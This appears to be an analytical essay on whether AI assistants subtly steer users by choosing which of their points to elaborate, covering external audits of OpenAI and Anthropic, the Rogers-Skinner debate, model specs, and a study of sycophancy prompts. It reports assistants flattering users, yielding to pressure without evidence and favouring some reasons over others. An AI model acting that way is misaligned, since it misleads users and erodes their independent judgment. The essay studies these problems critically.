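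In late 2026 the two best-known American AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had much the same access as the company's own staff, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six-member team has company laptops and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove certain categories of information, including customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

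A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would evaluate its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The details of Transluce's agreement are public. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff would spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. They would have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and could read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce for the work.

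Transluce's terms cover a large number of transcripts from training and evaluation runs but do not mention conversations with members of the public. The evaluators could use the transcripts to check whether OpenAI's own tests would detect selective elaboration, and they could run paired prompts on the models available to them. Without conversations from real users, they could not measure how the assistant responds to users' reasons for leaving a job, or what those users say next.

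Critics thought the OpenAI programme too limited in other ways. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

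Auditors with access to evidence may not be able to show it to readers. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. OpenAI can also request redactions from Transluce, which may not publish results about internal-only models. Transluce plans to report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

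Wider access to users' conversations would seriously compromise privacy. People tell assistants about illnesses, affairs and quarrels at work, and they describe husbands, sisters and managers who never agreed to be part of an audit. Removing names may not protect these people. If the only midwife in a small town tells an assistant that she is thinking of resigning, anyone who lives there could recognise her from the message.

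An auditor may not need to read most of the conversations. The company could run the auditor's codebook on a random sample and release only tables like the one for the 40 users, leaving out any cell with very few people. The auditor would then hand-check conversations from users who consented. But those users may write differently from the rest, so an annotator that works well on their messages could still make lopsided errors on everyone else's, and nobody outside the company would be able to tell.

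## What should an assistant that claims to follow the user say and do?

In *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior*, published in *Science* ten years before Truax's analysis of Rogers's recordings, Rogers and Skinner (1956) argued about whether a counsellor can avoid controlling a client. Their exchange is still a good guide to what a listener can honestly promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since made similar written promises.

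### The debate between Rogers and Skinner

Skinner argued that people control one another all the time, by teaching, praising, paying and governing, and that they dislike the word so much that they deny doing it. He had already claimed in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) that anyone who refuses to control others leaves that control to someone else. A client who seems to choose his own goals in therapy has learned what to want from his parents, his religion and his friends. Skinner also doubted that the counsellor had given up all control, since the counsellor would presumably step in if a client decided to become a better liar or to murder his boss.

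Rogers agreed that the therapist sets the conditions of therapy, that the client has little say in them, and that the therapist can predict some of the results. He accepted that therapy is, to that extent, external control of the kind Skinner described. But he thought the result was different, because the client would become more self-directing and pursue goals he had chosen himself. Rogers added that any use of science begins with somebody's choice of purpose, which science cannot supply, and he thought Skinner underestimated the danger of giving anyone such power.

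Skinner replied by asking for evidence that any client ever becomes truly self-directing. He conceded that the values he had recommended, such as health and productivity, were not final, but he thought the same was true of Rogers's.

Rogers's concession changes the nondirective claim from "I don't influence you" to "I influence you towards independence". The new claim is more believable, but it needs evidence that clients do become more independent. It also doesn't explain everything Truax found. Warmth might well help people become independent, but it is hard to see why giving extra warmth to clients who talk like the therapist would.

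Skinner's argument also has a weakness. Even if a client is never free of influence, it matters how many influences he has and whether they disagree. He can compare his counsellor's advice with different advice from his sister, priest and boss, while someone who takes every question to one assistant has less to compare. A company that earns money from continued use also has less reason than Rogers had to be glad when someone stops coming for help.

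### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the current version on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values. Rogers could have endorsed one of them, human agency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

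*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contains the passage closest to the 1956 debate. OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what someone really wants. The model should bring up things the user may have overlooked, such as the chance of regretting an angry email, and leave the decision to the user. This leaves open which things to bring up, and for whom. A model that urged angry users to wait, but never urged timid users to speak up, could follow the guidance in every reply and still make its users quieter.

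OpenAI has addressed selection more directly. It announced the February 2025 version of its Model Spec in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which said that models should avoid steering users with an agenda. McKay, in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, reports that this ruled out steering by selective emphasis or omission. But an agenda implies a purpose, and a model may pick up a leaning from raters' choices that nobody intended. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits OpenAI not to use system messages to compromise objectivity, but a recruitment site that builds on OpenAI's model writes its own system messages.

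Some of the defaults leave room for selective warmth. Users can override many of them, and Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that users could override the 2025 rule against sycophancy. OpenAI has since removed most of its detailed style guidance, so style depends more on each user's preferences, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The new section on memory also fits poorly with the promise of transparency. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should work what it remembers into its replies silently or naturally when it can. This makes conversation smoother, but a user may not realise that an old complaint about her manager is why the assistant has brought up her manager again.

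In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes the character it wants its models to have. It asks Claude to be non-deceptive and non-manipulative, and it counts selective emphasis among the ways of deceiving someone. It still allows Claude to be compassionate in choosing what to emphasise, as long as the result doesn't mislead. For example, Claude might tell a man whose dog died of a treatable illness that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, without claiming that nothing could have saved the dog.

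Anthropic adds a useful test: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This works for deliberate influence, but it can't detect a preference that shows only across thousands of conversations, because Claude would find nothing to be uncomfortable about in any one of them.

Neither company claims that its models always behave as described. OpenAI writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick quotes it, and Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their developers' own specifications, cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 as a case where a model departed from OpenAI's rules. OpenAI has since published a set of tests for such departures, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model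 Spec Evals*. A user can learn from these documents what a developer is aiming for, but not how evenly the assistant will treat her reasons.

### Can "I only reflect what you bring" be true?

Critics of Rogers asked whether a therapist can mirror a client perfectly, without selecting or interpreting anything. According to Macmillan's textbook, Rogers granted the point and said that accepting and understanding the client matters more.

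Suppose a user sends an assistant a message with ten points about her job, and the reply has room for three. The assistant has to select, because only a copy of her whole message would leave nothing out. It can choose the three points in 120 ways, all of which use only what she said. Choosing at random would favour no kind of point in the long run, but the reply might then restate her complaint about the car park and skip her daughter's illness.

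The claim "I only reflect what you bring" could still be true in a narrower sense. The assistant may add no opinions or facts of its own, which a user can check by reading the reply. It may also take up her reasons for leaving and for staying equally often, which she could check only by counting over many replies. But she will probably take the claim to mean that the assistant has no effect on what she thinks about next, and no listener can promise that. If the assistant elaborates on what she says, the claim is false even in the narrow sense, because elaborating means adding something.

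An assistant that claims only to follow the user would be more honest if it said, "I choose which of your points to develop, and that may affect what you think about next." This is less reassuring, and it would be true of Rogers as well.

### Where unequal treatment is right

An assistant should agree with true claims more readily than with false ones, and it should help someone plan a walk but not an assault. Accuracy and safety justify much of the selectivity that Huang and colleagues observed in Claude, but not all of it.

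They justify differences in what the assistant endorses or helps with, but much less often differences in how it treats the person. *FIGS* gives the example of a man who believes the earth is flat and whose friends have just humiliated him for it. The assistant should tell him that the earth is round, but it has no reason to be colder about the humiliation than it would be with anyone else.

Accuracy can also justify giving strong reasons more attention than weak ones, but it can't justify a general preference for leaving a job or for staying in one. An assistant that gives a reason for staying less attention than an equally strong reason for leaving can't defend this as accuracy. When a user describes a quarrel, the assistant has heard only one side, so to be accurate it should usually withhold a verdict.

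A developer may also want its assistant to favour community or independence, though neither accuracy nor safety requires it. The developer can defend this as a choice of values, as Rogers defended his. But users can accept or reject the choice only if the developer tells them about it.

### Telling models to put accuracy first

If much bad selectivity comes from pleasing the user, the obvious remedy is to tell the assistant to give more weight to accuracy. *FIGS* tested this in September 2026 with eight models and 500 invented scenarios. Sycophancy was the subject of 390 scenarios, and the other 110 tested "calibrated validation", or acknowledging a user's feelings and circumstances accurately and without overdoing it.

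One set of guidelines has seven rules for sycophancy and three for validation, illustrated with the example of a team lead whose colleague has missed a deadline. The frustrated team lead suspects that the delay was deliberate and wants a draft complaint to review. The assistant should acknowledge the frustration, say that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent, draft a factual complaint and let the team lead decide whether to send it. It should keep its position if the team lead merely insists, but change it if the team lead produces a message in which the colleague admits to sabotage.

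With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26.2 per cent (Grok 4.6) to 64.4 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the relevant scenarios. The most common fault was giving in to pressure without new evidence. Ninety-four per cent of the failures the judge cited, and 99 per cent of the most severe ones, occurred after the first reply.

Prompting the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, and Gemini's rate fell to 7.4 per cent. But all eight also failed more often to give support when it was warranted, and the increase was statistically significant for the five in the table.

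| Model | Validation failures, ordinary prompt | Validation failures, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |

For Gemini, the accuracy prompt prevented about 222 sycophantic conversations out of 390 but caused 40 more validation failures out of 110. About half of the validation failures were severe, whereas 93 per cent of the remaining sycophancy failures were mild. In most of the validation failures, the models ignored or misdescribed what the user had said about their own feelings.

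The researchers then wrote a third prompt, which kept the rules about accuracy but asked for proportionate warmth. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more on the four models they tried, and no model failed more than two of the 110 validation scenarios. Gemini was still sycophantic in 24.9 per cent of scenarios with this prompt, so the accuracy prompt was better at reducing sycophancy. The result shows that a model can be both firmer and kind, but the same wording may not work elsewhere, because the researchers adjusted it by hand to do well on their own rules.

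The users in these conversations were simulated, so nobody was hurt by a cold reply or misled by a flattering one. *FIGS* also doesn't compare users who lean in opposite directions, so it doesn't show whether an accuracy prompt makes an assistant equally brisk with everyone or brisker with people whose plans it treats as doubtful. The second would be a new kind of selectivity.

### Stating the aims openly

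A developer could stop claiming that its assistant only follows the user and say what the assistant tends to encourage. Counsellors who use motivational interviewing are already open about this, at least with one another, since their manuals tell them to favour talk of change. An assistant for problem drinkers could tell its users at the start that it favours such talk.

A developer can state only the aims it knows about, so a leaning that came from raters' choices will be left out until somebody measures it. General warnings are a poor substitute, and in Chandra and colleagues' model they did not always protect even a perfect reasoner. A measured result would help more, such as "In tests, this assistant developed reasons for leaving a job more often than reasons for staying." Even that could steer people, because a user who learns what a listener favours may start to supply it.

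### Evenness, and the other side's best point

The developer could instead train the assistant to follow up on a user's comparable reasons for and against a choice at similar rates. This addresses the problem directly, and paired prompts can show whether it has worked. But someone has to decide which kinds of statement to balance, and an assistant that gave equal attention to reasons for leaving and reasons for staying could still ignore everything a user said about her marriage.

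The assistant could also raise the strongest point against whatever the user is leaning towards. She has probably thought less about that side, so she may learn more from it than from another reason for what she already wants. Raising it would also interrupt the cycle in which the user's leaning and the assistant's replies strengthen each other.

Always offering the other side, though, steers the user in the opposite direction. A woman who has finally decided to leave a violent husband doesn't need the best case for staying. Anderson and colleagues warn that even in ordinary decisions, heavy-handed guidance can provoke people to resist it or stop listening. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, players also did better with random examples than with examples chosen to prove them wrong. An assistant might do better to ask whether the user wants the other side, and to offer it unasked mainly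 when the user is about to do something that can't be undone.

### Letting the user set the manner

Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would have to give a brief reason whenever it pushed back, and the user could overrule it. This answers part of Skinner's charge, because the user would have some say in the conditions.

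Skinner would have asked where the user's choice came from. After a year with an agreeable assistant, a user may choose the concierge because she is used to agreement, and the people who most need a coach may be the least likely to pick one. The right role can also change during a conversation. Anderson and colleagues describe users who mentioned lost sleep and growing distress while the assistant carried on as an enthusiastic collaborator.

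The choice of role also doesn't determine which statements the assistant favours. A coach could challenge every reason the user gives for staying and none of her reasons for leaving, and she would think she was getting the rigour she had asked for.

### Showing users what the assistant encouraged

Selectivity shows up only over many replies, so the assistant's developer could count them and show the user the result. After a month of conversations about her job, she might see a summary like this invented example.

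| | You mentioned | The assistant developed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for leaving | 40 | 32 |
| Reasons for staying | 30 | 9 |

She could not have worked this out from memory, and it gives her something specific to ask about. She might decide the assistant was right, because her reasons for leaving were better, or she might ask it to return to the 21 reasons for staying that it had passed over.

A separate program should do the counting, since an assistant that describes its own conduct may tell her what she wants to hear. The program will make mistakes, and some users will read the table as advice. The table is also selective, which is a harder problem. It has a row for leaving and a row for staying, but none for her mother's illness, which she mentioned twelve times and the assistant followed up on once. She could define the rows herself, but she would first have to notice how often she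 mentioned her mother.
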